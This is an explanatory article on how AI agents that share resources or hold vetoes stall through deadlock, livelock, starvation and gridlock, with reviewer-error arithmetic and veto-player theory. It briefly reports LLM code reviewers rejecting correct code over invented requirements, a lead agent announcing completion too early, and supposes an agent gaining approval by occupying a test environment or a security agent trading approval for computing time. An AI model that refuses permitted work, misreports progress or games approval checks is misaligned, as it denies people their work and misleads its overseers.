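# Deadlock, livelock and gridlock among AI agents that can block one another

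## How agents come to block one another

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as reading files, calling tools, changing settings and checking the results. Organisations increasingly run several agents at once on the same files, servers or documents. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one commercial system that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job. When agents share resources, or when one needs another's consent to act, the whole group can stall even though every agent works as its designers intended. Computer scientists have studied such stalls since the 1960s, when operating systems began to run many programs at once. Political scientists study a similar problem in legislatures, where a bill fails because someone with a veto prefers the current law.

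A company might run its web service on one computing cluster, a pool of machines under common control, and have three agents look after it. The deployment agent releases new versions of the service. The security agent checks each version for weaknesses and must approve it before it goes live. The cost agent monitors the bill and must approve any new spending. The cluster has only one test environment, a copy of the live service where an agent can try out a release before customers see it.

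An agent on this cluster can block another by holding a resource the other needs or by withholding consent, as in a veto. For example, the security agent cannot use the test environment while the deployment agent occupies it. The environment becomes free when the deployment agent finishes, and an administrator could also seize it and hand it over without making it less useful. Consent depends on how the agent evaluates the proposal, so waiting alone does not produce it. If an administrator forces the security agent to approve, the approval no longer reflects the agent's evaluation, which was the reason for asking.

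Designers let agents block one another to prevent conflicts between tasks that run at the same time. Lyu and colleagues describe such a conflict in a live cluster. One agent had to repair several services that a faulty update had left running a bad software image (the packaged program that a server runs). Another agent had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services that would later take a small share of real traffic. The repair agent listed the broken services before the canary existed, and the canary agent copied the image before the repair. Both reported success, but the canary was left with the bad image. Making one agent wait for the other to finish, in either order, would have prevented this. Across ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues built around such conflicts, agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials.

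### Four ways to stall

In a deadlock, each member of a group waits for another member, so none can proceed. The deployment agent installs a release in the test environment and keeps the environment while it waits for approval. The security agent cannot approve the release until it has run its own check in the same environment. Both will wait until something outside the pair intervenes. Meanwhile, the cost agent keeps working, so a dashboard for the whole cluster may look healthy.

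In a livelock, the agents keep responding to one another, but the group makes no progress. For example, a security agent demands extra logging as a condition of approval, and a cost agent vetoes the expense of storing the logs. A deployment agent takes the logging out, the security agent objects again, the logging goes back in, and the cycle repeats. Each reply makes sense given the message before it, so a person skimming the transcript would think the conversation was productive. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes a two-party version among sales and negotiation agents under the name "polite loops". Every turn is fluent and on topic, but the other side rejects it, and the next turn repeats the same approach in new words.

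Starvation means that one agent goes without what it needs indefinitely while others proceed. Suppose the cost agent needs an hour of computing each night to add up the day's spending, but the scheduler puts the deployment agent's release work first, and there is always more of it. The cost agent never gets its hour, even though the scheduler never deadlocks, so preventing deadlock does not prevent starvation. The harm can spread, because the cost agent goes on granting and refusing consent based on old figures.

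Gridlock is the state in which no available change is acceptable to every agent with a veto, so things stay as they are. Suppose a security agent, a cost agent and a release agent can each veto changes to a cluster. Keeping logs for longer improves security but raises the bill, so the cost agent refuses. Running fewer machines saves money but slows down releases, so the release agent refuses. Lighter checks speed up releases but weaken security, so the security agent refuses. The cluster keeps its present configuration, even though no agent holds a lock or is waiting for an answer. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the fallback, meaning what happens when the agents reach no agreement. Here the fallback is the present configuration, so the vetoes are useful if it is sound and harmful if they prevent the agents from fixing a known hole in it.

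Writers do not use these terms consistently. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery* also describes "compliance deadlocks", in which the other side won't proceed unless the agent does something its rules forbid, such as clicking a link, and the agent keeps politely declining. These are cases of gridlock, because neither side holds a resource the other could use and the two have no acceptable move in common. Traffic gridlock, despite its name, is a true deadlock.

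### The four conditions for a deadlock over resources

The standard analysis dates from 1971, when Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, surveyed what operating-system designers then knew about the problem. Their opening example has the same shape as the one on the cluster. One task controls the only channel to a disk and is waiting for a second task to finish updating a file, while the second task needs the disk before it can go on. They list four conditions, all of which must hold for a deadlock to arise:

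1. Mutual exclusion: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need. Two agents in the test environment at the same time would spoil each other's results, so only one may use it.
2. Hold and wait (Coffman and colleagues call it the "wait for" condition): a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more. The deployment agent keeps the test environment while it waits for approval.
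3. No preemption: nothing can forcibly take a resource from a task that has not finished with it. The cluster has no mechanism for evicting the deployment agent halfway through.
4. Circular wait: the tasks form a closed chain in which each holds something that the next one requests. The deployment agent needs an approval that only the security agent can give, and the security agent needs the environment that the deployment agent holds.

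Calling an approval a "resource" stretches the word slightly, but Coffman and colleagues already apply it to programs and data, and in factories to people and input information. The term fits only while the security agent is able and ready to give its verdict and lacks nothing but the test environment. Once the agent has run the check and refused approval, the circular wait is over, and freeing the test environment will not settle the disagreement that remains.

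Some of these conditions come from the resource itself, and others from design decisions. Coffman and colleagues note that a resource may be impossible to preempt by its nature, or may only seem so because nobody built a way to preempt it. They add that when seizing a resource destroys work already done, the loss can be effectively infinite.

A deadlock can also become certain well before any agent is stuck. Coffman and colleagues use a diagram, which they credit to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that plots the progress of two tasks along two axes. Once the pair enters a certain region of the diagram, deadlock is inevitable, even though both tasks are still running normally. On the cluster, the pair enters that region when the deployment agent takes the test environment and plans to keep it until approval comes, which might be an hour before the security agent asks for the environment.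 A wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for, shows the circle only after it has closed. The circle proves a deadlock only if there is one resource of each kind. If the cluster had two identical test environments, an agent outside the circle might be using the other one and could free it at any moment.

The same paper uses a traffic jam as an example. Four cars stand at the corners of a square of one-way streets, each in the space that the car behind it needs. The jam meets all four conditions: two cars cannot share a space, no car can leave its space before it gets the next one, nobody will remove a car, and the cars are waiting for one another in a circle. Warehouse robots get stuck in the same way. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found that simple traffic rules remained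 competitive where the robots had room to manoeuvre, while learned strategies did better in complex, congested layouts.

Gridlock among vetoes needs none of the four conditions for deadlock. Any number of agents can consider a proposed configuration at once, so there is no mutual exclusion. The agents are not waiting for anything or holding anything that could be seized. There is no circular wait either, because each agent responds based on the proposal and its own criteria, whether or not another agent has moved first. The standard cures for deadlock therefore do nothing for gridlock. If an engineer took the test environment away from the deployment agent, or bought a second one, the three agents would still accept exactly the same configurations as before. Ending the gridlock takes a new proposal, a change in what some agent will accept, or a change in who has a veto.

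### Safety, liveness and the trouble with vetoes

Computer scientists distinguish between a system's safety properties, which guarantee that something bad never happens, and its liveness properties, which guarantee that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. Lights that show green in both directions at once violate safety, while a light stuck on red violates liveness. A driver waiting at the red light can't tell whether it is broken or just slow.

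The exact definitions explain why that driver cannot tell. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some finite opening part σᵢ such that no continuation β puts σᵢβ in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β for which αβ is in P. A breach of safety therefore happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired, whereas a breach of liveness has no such moment because the good thing might still happen later.

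Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property and freedom from starvation as a liveness property, although both seem to concern progress. They differ because a deadlock begins at an identifiable point and cannot end on its own, whereas a starved agent could always get the next turn. Freedom from livelock is also a liveness property, since the next round of objections might be the last. No monitor can ever catch a violation of a liveness property such as "the security agent eventually decides", but a monitor with a clock can check the safety property "the security agent decides within an hour". A designer who sets a timeout replaces the first guarantee with the second, and will sometimes interrupt an agent that was only slow.

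Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that a release never leave testing before the security agent approves it, and that approval eventually come. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Each is trivial to satisfy alone, since a cluster can meet the first by shipping nothing and the second by approving every release immediately.

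A veto protects safety but puts liveness at risk, because each additional agent with the power to refuse may catch a bad action that the others missed but may also block a good one. The harder problem is that a careless way of restoring progress can defeat the veto altogether. Suppose an engineer resolves the deadlock on the cluster with a rule that counts thirty minutes of silence as approval. The security agent was silent because it could not get into the test environment, so the release ships unchecked. The deployment agent can now obtain approval for anything by occupying the test environment for half an hour, whether or not it intends to.

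Counting silence as refusal is usually the cautious choice, but it is dangerous when the release patches a security hole that attackers are already using, because silence then leaves the hole open by default. Either rule can do harm even when all three agents behave correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

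### What changes with language models

Most of this theory applies to language models, although it wasn't written with them in mind, but the timescale is different. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents hold locks for minutes where a database transaction would hold them for milliseconds, because agents generate text between operations, and that whole tasks can run for hours or days. Agents also search entire code repositories to find one thing, so under a locking scheme they lock far more than they change. Lyu and colleagues tried two-phase locking, the classic database method in which each task locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, and the runs were only 1.04 times as fast as having the agents take turns. The workloads were designed to cause contention, so the deadlock rate doesn't predict what would happen in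 an ordinary office, but in general, agents' locks overlap more often the longer they are held.

It has also become harder to detect which agent is waiting for which. An operating system can track which program is waiting for which lock because the program has to request it. A language model's plan may say only "attack after your teammate arrives", to take an example from *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies teams of game-playing agents. The software that carries out the plan cannot reliably check or enforce that instruction. *SyncPlan* therefore makes the model write each wait as an explicit step that names the other agent and the milestone, so that a program can search for circular waits. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) finds the same weakness inside single agents. In 42 of 70 open-source agent projects, one model chooses each next step by reading an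 ever-growing record, so the rule "change the code, then run the tests" exists only as text the model has to keep track of.

On the cluster, the deployment agent might write "will proceed once security is happy" in a shared channel. No lock table records that wait, and the security agent may not know that anything depends on it. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) lists unanswered requests that stall dependent work among the ways teams of agents fail. It ties each necessary wait to a particular action and uses a timeout to alert a supervising agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends messages with fixed fields instead of free text, which would help. But its long glossary of failure modes has no entry for deadlock, livelock or gridlock, so a reviewer using it as a checklist could easily miss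 all three.

Finally, copies of one model can block one another because they tend to act alike. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) illustrates this with Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle, in which each diner needs two forks and shares each with a neighbour. If identical agents all reach for the left fork first, they deadlock immediately. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case of livelock. Two copies of a model had to clear eight balls from a table in at most ten steps without exchanging messages, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them picked it. The agents picked the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. With the model's randomness turned off, they completed no episodes.

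Randomness helps only to a limited extent. Yuan and colleagues show that if both agents draw from the same distribution over K targets, their chance of choosing different ones is at most 1 − 1/K, which is seven in eight when eight balls remain and one in two when two remain. Asking each agent to predict the other raised the success rate, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time on this task, since an agent that simulates its own copy mostly reproduces its own reasoning.

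Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not make any failing episode succeed either. The labels distinguished the agents but did not assign each ball to one of them. Likewise, the names "deployment agent" and "security agent" do not determine which agent gets the test environment first.

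## Choosing which agents may block, and how many

The right number of agents with a veto depends on how often reviewers let bad actions through, how often they stop good ones, and how much harm each error does. On the cluster, the security agent might miss a vulnerability in a release, or the cost agent might misread a bill and hold up a good release.

### The arithmetic for independent reviewers

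Suppose n agents review every proposed action. Each misses a bad action with probability m and wrongly objects to a good one with probability f, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough to block an action, a bad action passes only when all n reviewers miss it, which has probability mⁿ. A good action passes only when all n approve it, so the reviewers block it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

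A designer can also require k objections before a block takes effect. If each reviewer objects with probability q, the chance of exactly j objections is C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. For a bad action, q is 1 − m, and the chance that it passes is the sum of the terms from j = 0 to k − 1. For a good action, q is f, and the chance that the reviewers block it is the sum of the terms from j = k to n.

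Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of bad actions and wrongly object to 5% of good ones. If any one of them can block an action, 0.3³ = 2.7% of bad actions pass and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of good ones are blocked. If two must object, bad actions pass whenever at most one reviewer notices, so 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6% of them pass.

| Rule | Bad actions that pass | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
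| One reviewer alone | 30% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, all must object | 65.7% | 0.01% |

Requiring two objections out of three lets through fewer bad proposals and stops fewer good ones than relying on a single reviewer. Choosing between that rule and the single-objection rule requires judging how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, B the harm from letting a bad one through and G the harm from stopping a good one. Letting any one reviewer block does less harm overall when p × B × 0.189 is greater than (1 − p) × G × 0.135, where the decimals are the differences between the two rules' rows in the table. If one proposal in twenty is bad, this requires B to be more than about 14 times G. If one in a hundred is bad, B must be more than about 71 times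 G.

The single-objection rule also causes many wrong vetoes when most proposals are good. Out of 1,000 proposals with 50 bad ones, the three reviewers would block about 49 bad actions and 135 good ones, so nearly three in four vetoes would be mistakes. An operator who sees that record may start overriding vetoes by habit. A fourth reviewer would reduce the share of bad actions that get through from 2.7% to 0.8%, but would raise the share of good actions blocked from 14.3% to 18.5%.

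Real reviewers may have very different error rates from these. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on programs with audited labels. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, wrongful rejections rose to 16.0%. Some of the programs counted as wrongly rejected turned out to have real defects, so the true rates of wrongful rejection are probably lower.

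If three independent reviewers each object to 10.6% of good programs and miss 1.0% of faulty ones, letting any one of them block would stop 28.5% of good programs. Requiring two objections would reduce that to 3.1% and let only 0.03% of faulty programs pass. For reviewers like these, the single-objection rule stops many more good programs and catches almost no additional faulty ones, though faults in a live release may be harder to spot than faults in a benchmark.

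*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. In some cases the model rejected the code for violating a requirement it had invented. In others it cited possible problems with rounding or unusual inputs that the stated requirements did not cover. A designer can reduce such errors by writing down what an agent may object to, which takes less work than changing the number of vetoes.

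### Reviewers with different expertise

The formulas assume that every reviewer can recognise every kind of fault, which is not true on the cluster. Suppose only the security agent can recognise a security hole, and the other two agents each object to the release by accident 5% of the time. If one objection is enough to block the release, the hole gets through 27% of the time. If two are needed, it gets through 93% of the time, because the other agents rarely object too. Requiring two objections therefore works well when the three reviewers are interchangeable, but it rarely stops a fault that only one of them can recognise.

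Extra vetoes from agents without the relevant expertise do little good either. When only the security agent reviews changes, the hole gets through 30% of the time, compared with 27% when all three agents review them, but wrongful blocks fall from 14.3% to 5%. So a designer should let a single specialist block an action within its own field and keep that field narrow. The cost agent, for example, needs a veto over changes that affect spending but not over spelling corrections.

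### Why copies of one model count for less

Three copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same action. If they always agree, the group lets through 30% of bad actions and stops 5% of good ones under any of the rules, just like a single reviewer. Most groups fall between this and full independence. In a simple model, all three reviewers give one common verdict in a share c of cases and decide independently in the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then c.

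| | Independent | Correlation 0.56 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can block: bad actions that pass | 2.7% | 18.0% | 30% |
| Any one can block: good actions stopped | 14.3% | 9.1% | 5% |
| Two must object: bad actions that pass | 21.6% | 26.3% | 30% |
| Two must object: good actions stopped | 0.7% | 3.1% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.56, the single-objection rule lets through nearly seven times as many bad actions as the formula that assumes independence predicts, but stops only about a third fewer good ones.

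The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well models pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper measures this overlap as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three models carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

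As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could have exceeded about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Some of these shared errors are arguable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct.

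Other experiments found less overlap. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked agents' work against detailed criteria, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems but was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. Overlap seems to depend heavily on the task, so a designer would do best to test the reviewers on known bad actions of the kind they will face and count how many they all miss.

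The evidence suggests that copies of a single model fail on largely the same tasks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which two instances of one model worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. The second instance took over the first one's work, so an early mistake may have caused some of the later ones. Using a different model reduced the association between their failures, but changing only the vendor did not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to agree when both were wrong if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were more accurate.

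The same problem arises between a reviewer and the agent whose work it reviews. If the deployment and security agents run on one model, the security agent may overlook the same cases that the deployment agent failed to handle. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared pairs of reviews of code and documents. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the known errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and used one of the more favourable pairings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

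Diversity also has a drawback when every reviewer holds a veto. Hossain and colleagues got far more independent information by adding five small open models to six leading ones, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. Stronger judges can outvote a weak one in a majority vote, but a weak judge with a veto can block good work every time it is wrong.

### A production system built on vetoes

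Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) argue for many vetoes in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, using data from a working product. They all work at Isotopes AI, which built the product to do financial analysis for customers. A planning agent divides each request into steps and writes acceptance criteria, and the user approves both before work begins. Other agents then write and run code, and critics check the results. Each critic can reject work in its own field without a vote, and the team then tries again under the same plan. Writers and critics use models from different companies to make shared errors less likely.

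In one task, the system had to match nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The code critic rejected the data from the healthcare invoices because the invoice numbers were missing, and the team needed four attempts to extract them. Without the rejection, the later steps would have run normally on incomplete data and produced a plausible report. This is a good case for a veto because the critic was checking for something definite and the team could fix the fault.

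Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that the system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them across 522 production sessions. That figure is based on the 481 sessions (92.1%) that ended without the user rejecting the result. But 130 of those passed on the first attempt, so the critics had nothing to intercept. The critics rejected work in the other 392 of the 522 sessions, including 41 in which the user also rejected the final result. A fairer interception rate is therefore 351 out of 392, or 89.5%.

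Even that figure counts every rejection by a critic as a real error. If a critic rejected good work and then approved the next version, the session counted as a successful recovery. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure wrongful rejections, and these could be numerous because a session contains many reviews. In an eight-step task like the invoice one, a critic that rejected 5% of good steps would do so at least once in about a third of sessions. The count also misses any error the user failed to notice.

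The reported overhead of 38.6% should also be read with care. It is the share of credits, the units customers pay in, spent on second and later attempts in the 392 sessions with retries. Retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts and took up 21.8% of processing time.

| Extra attempts | Sessions | Share of credits spent on retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 157 | 19.6% |
| 3–5 | 126 | 31.8% |
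| 6 or more | 109 | 48.1% |

The 109 sessions with the most retries used 68% of the credits spent on retries. A limit on attempts would save much of that spending, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues do not report how many of these long sessions ended well, so we can't tell from their data where to set the limit.

If a team keeps failing, the system asks the user for a new plan. It reports policy breaches to the user immediately, and when critics reject work for contradictory reasons, it refers the conflict to a human. This last route was never really tested in the 522 sessions, because the critics judged different aspects of the work and never disagreed. The cluster's security and cost agents are more likely to disagree, because a single change to the logs affects both.

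Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran the invoice task with a single agent, which got the right answer in 6 of 10 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for the full system. They describe the comparison as illustrative. There were few trials, and the full system differs from the single agent in many ways besides its vetoes.

### When one gate holds up hundreds of agents

In 2026, engineers at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents work for a week on an experimental web browser (Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*). At first, every worker's code had to pass through an "integrator", an agent that checked quality across the whole project and merged the changes. The integrator quickly became a bottleneck, and the engineers removed it. In an earlier account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin says the workers could already resolve conflicts among themselves.

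The integrator's main problem was capacity. After its removal, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. A single reviewer checking them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each, so it would have delayed the project even without wrongly rejecting anything. The error formulas don't account for capacity, so a designer has to check separately that each reviewer can keep up with the proposals.

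The engineers also tried requiring the code to be completely correct before every commit. Any agent could then block all the others by mistake, because one typo or one changed interface could stop the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix the fault, and many of them tried at once and overwrote one another's changes.

Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. Lin suggests that such a system still needs a separate "green" branch, a version of the code that an agent regularly copies and repairs before release. Lin gives no error rates or controlled comparison, and Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser. The engineers also removed an independent judge that had decided when work was finished. The lead agent later began to announce completion too early, although Lin attributes this to the agent having too many jobs.

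The trade works because agents can correct a bad commit later. If agents introduce ten faults an hour and fix each within half an hour, about five faults exist at any moment, however long the system runs. Irreversible mistakes add up. An agent that wrongly deletes ten customer records an hour, with no backup, will have destroyed 240 by the next day. Sending money to a fraudster or publishing a password can't be undone either. On the cluster, the agents could change code freely in the test environment and face vetoes only when a release is about to reach customers.

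### Seventy clearances in Oakland

Political scientists worked out what happens when a project needs many approvals long before AI agents existed. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) describes a federal project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, by building an aircraft hangar and a terminal. The money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened (O'Toole, 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*). Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of approvals needed, which they put at about seventy.

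If each independent approval has a 99% chance, the chance of getting all seventy is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%. At 95% each, it is under 3%. This is the single-objection formula with n = 70, so a project can fail although hardly anyone opposes it. The participants can even all want the project and still stop it, whereas the political theory of veto players starts from what each participant wants.

Bowen replied in 1982 that people who need approvals can ask again after a refusal. If each request has a 95% chance, a second independent try raises the chance of each approval to 99.75% and the chance of getting all seventy to 84%. They can also bundle approvals together, and ten packages with a 95% chance each would all pass 60% of the time. Early approvals may make later ones more likely, and a smaller project may need fewer approvals.

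Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and argued that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, wrote that researchers had hardly investigated the thesis further since Bowen's critique, though it was still common among policy makers. The calculation is best read as a warning about long chains of approval, since its exact percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has confirmed.

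Bowen's tactics can weaken a veto when agents use them, because they help bad proposals as well as good ones. Suppose the deployment agent may ask each of the three reviewers, who each miss 30% of bad actions, up to three times. If each answer is independent, a reviewer approves a bad action at least once with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, and all three do so 28% of the time, compared with 2.7% when the agent may ask each only once. Bundling can hide a bad change among good ones. Momentum may make a reviewer that sees two approvals look less carefully, so reviewers should give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

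Retries are much safer when the proposal has changed in response to the objection, as it did when the invoice team went back for the missing numbers. A system can enforce this by recording each refusal with its reason and rejecting any resubmission that leaves the disputed part unchanged.

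## Predicting gridlock from what each agent will accept

Agents often refuse a proposal they understand because they prefer things as they are, a possibility left out of the arithmetic for independent reviewers, which treats a wrongful refusal as an accident. Asking such an agent again won't help, but a designer who knows what each agent wants can work out in advance which changes will fail. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) developed a theory for predicting this in governments in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a policy change requires, such as the US president, the Senate or a party in a coalition. Each has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and accepts any proposal closer to that point than the status quo is. The proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo form the "winset", and the result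 is gridlock when the winset is empty.

### Three agents and one number

Suppose the agents on the cluster must agree on how many days to keep logs. The cost agent prefers 2 days. The deployment agent prefers 5, enough to trace a fault in the latest release, and the security agent prefers 9. The further a setting is from an agent's ideal, in either direction, the more that agent dislikes it.

If the cluster keeps logs for 4 days, no change can pass, because the cost agent rejects any increase and the other two reject any decrease. No change can pass at any other setting from 2 to 9 days either. If the cluster keeps logs for 12 days, all three agents want fewer. The security agent's ideal is 9 days, 3 fewer than the current setting, so it accepts anything between 6 and 12 days. The other two also accept everything in that range, so any setting within it can pass.

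In general, if the lowest ideal point is L and the highest is H, every setting from L to H is stable. From a status quo q above H, the winset runs from 2H − q to q, and from a q below L, it runs from q to 2L − q. If the security agent wanted 11 days instead of 9, the stable range would run from 2 to 11, and only settings between 10 and 12 could replace 12. Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player, or moving one further from another along the same line, never enlarges the winset. The theory predicts stability better than change, because a large winset permits a change but doesn't cause anyone to propose it.

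When several settings could pass, the result depends on who makes the proposal. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses "agenda setter" for a player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agenda setter picks the setting it likes best from the winset.

| Days if no agreement | What all three accept | Cost agent proposes | Deployment agent proposes | Security agent proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
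| 0 | Between 0 and 4 | 2 | Just under 4 | Just under 4 |
| 4 | Nothing | 4 stays | 4 stays | 4 stays |
| 12 | Between 6 and 12 | Just over 6 | Just over 6 | 9 |
| 20 | Anything under 20 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The proposer's influence grows as the status quo gets worse. When the status quo is 20 days, whichever agent proposes gets exactly what it wants, but at 4 days being the proposer gives an agent no advantage.

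The first row could describe a cluster with a full disk, where failing to agree means keeping no logs. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be more exact than "status quo" for this reason. The fallback matters as much as the vetoes. With a fallback of 0 days the agents settle below 4, and with a fallback of 12 they settle above 6, although their preferences are the same in both cases.

### Vetoes that make no difference

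Removing the deployment agent's veto leaves the stable range at 2 to 9, and a current setting of 12 days can still be changed to anything between 6 and 12. This is because the deployment agent's ideal lies between those of the cost and security agents, so it prefers any change they both prefer. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Removing the security agent's veto instead would shrink the stable range to between 2 and 5, so counting vetoes is a poor way to predict gridlock.

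*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a short proof that the rule holds for any number of issues. Suppose all the existing veto players prefer X to the status quo, but a new player prefers the status quo. A line halfway between the two options, at right angles to the segment that joins them, separates everyone who prefers X from the new player. The new player therefore can't be located among the existing ones, which means that a player who is among them can never be the only one to object.

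A designer could consider removing an absorbed veto, because it adds the risk of a mistaken refusal without changing which proposals the agents would accept if they judged correctly. But the veto may be worth keeping if the agent catches errors that the others miss, or if it cares about something besides the number of days. The theory leaves out the first possibility because it assumes that players never make mistakes.

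### Several issues, packages and payments

Suppose the agents must also decide how many security scans to run each day. The cost agent wants 2 days of logs and 2 scans, and the security agent wants 9 of each. The cluster currently keeps 4 days of logs and runs 8 scans. On either issue alone, the two are deadlocked in the everyday sense, since the current setting lies between their ideals. But both would accept a package of 6 days and 6 scans, because it is closer to both ideals. The straight-line distance from the ideal falls from 6.3 to 5.7 for the cost agent and from 5.1 to 4.2 for the security agent.

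With two issues, the stable region for two agents is the line segment between their ideal points, and for three it is the triangle those points form. The present setting of 4 days and 8 scans lies off the segment, so the package can pass. If the deployment agent also has a veto and wants 5 days and 5 scans, its ideal point is on the segment and its veto makes no difference. But if it can't release anything until a scan has run, it may want 5 days and 12 scans. The present setting then falls inside the triangle and nothing can pass, although the agent's veto would still make no difference if logs were the only issue.

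These results depend on strong assumptions. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that Tsebelis weights every issue equally and rules out side payments. He argues that hardly anything general would follow without these assumptions, because many veto players could agree easily if each cared about a different issue.

A side payment can break a stalemate even when only one issue is at stake. Suppose each agent values a day's distance from its ideal at one credit of computing time. If the setting moves from 4 days to 5, the cost agent loses one credit and the other two gain one each. If those two together pay the cost agent a credit and a half, all three come out ahead. With such payments, the only stable setting is 5 days, because no move from there creates a surplus to share. Tsebelis sets aside a related deal, in which a player gives way now in return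 for a promise on a later issue, because allowing it would make almost any outcome acceptable.

Compensating an agent for dropping an objection is reasonable when the disagreement is over convenience or money, but a security agent that accepts computing time in exchange for passing an unsafe release has failed to do its job. A designer who allows trades should list the objections that agents may not trade away.

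### When fewer than all must agree

A designer can also end gridlock by requiring fewer agents to consent. Suppose n agents have ideal points x₁ to xₙ, in increasing order, and a change needs the consent of k of them, where k is more than half. An increase passes only if at least k agents want more, and a decrease only if at least k want less, so no change can pass if the status quo lies between xₙ₋ₖ₊₁ and xₖ. For the three agents on the cluster, unanimity makes every value from 2 to 9 stable, while a two-out-of-three rule makes only 5 stable.

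Keith Krehbiel applied this reasoning to the US Congress in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*, where he called the stable range the "gridlock interval". Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the order of moves: the median legislator proposes a bill, a three-fifths vote can end a filibuster (a minority's attempt to block a vote by prolonging debate), the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto by two-thirds. In a single chamber of 100 members with a president on the far left, a move to the right needs 67 votes to override the veto, so it fails unless the 34th member from the left supports it. A move to the left needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, so it fails unless the 60th member from the left supports it. Any policy between those two members' positions is stable.

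The interval remains when one party controls both branches. The Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the book emphasises that gridlock is normal under one-party control too. The political scientist David Mayhew found about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government, which Tsebelis explains by the filibuster. If the Senate needs 60 votes, the minority party nearly always has a say.

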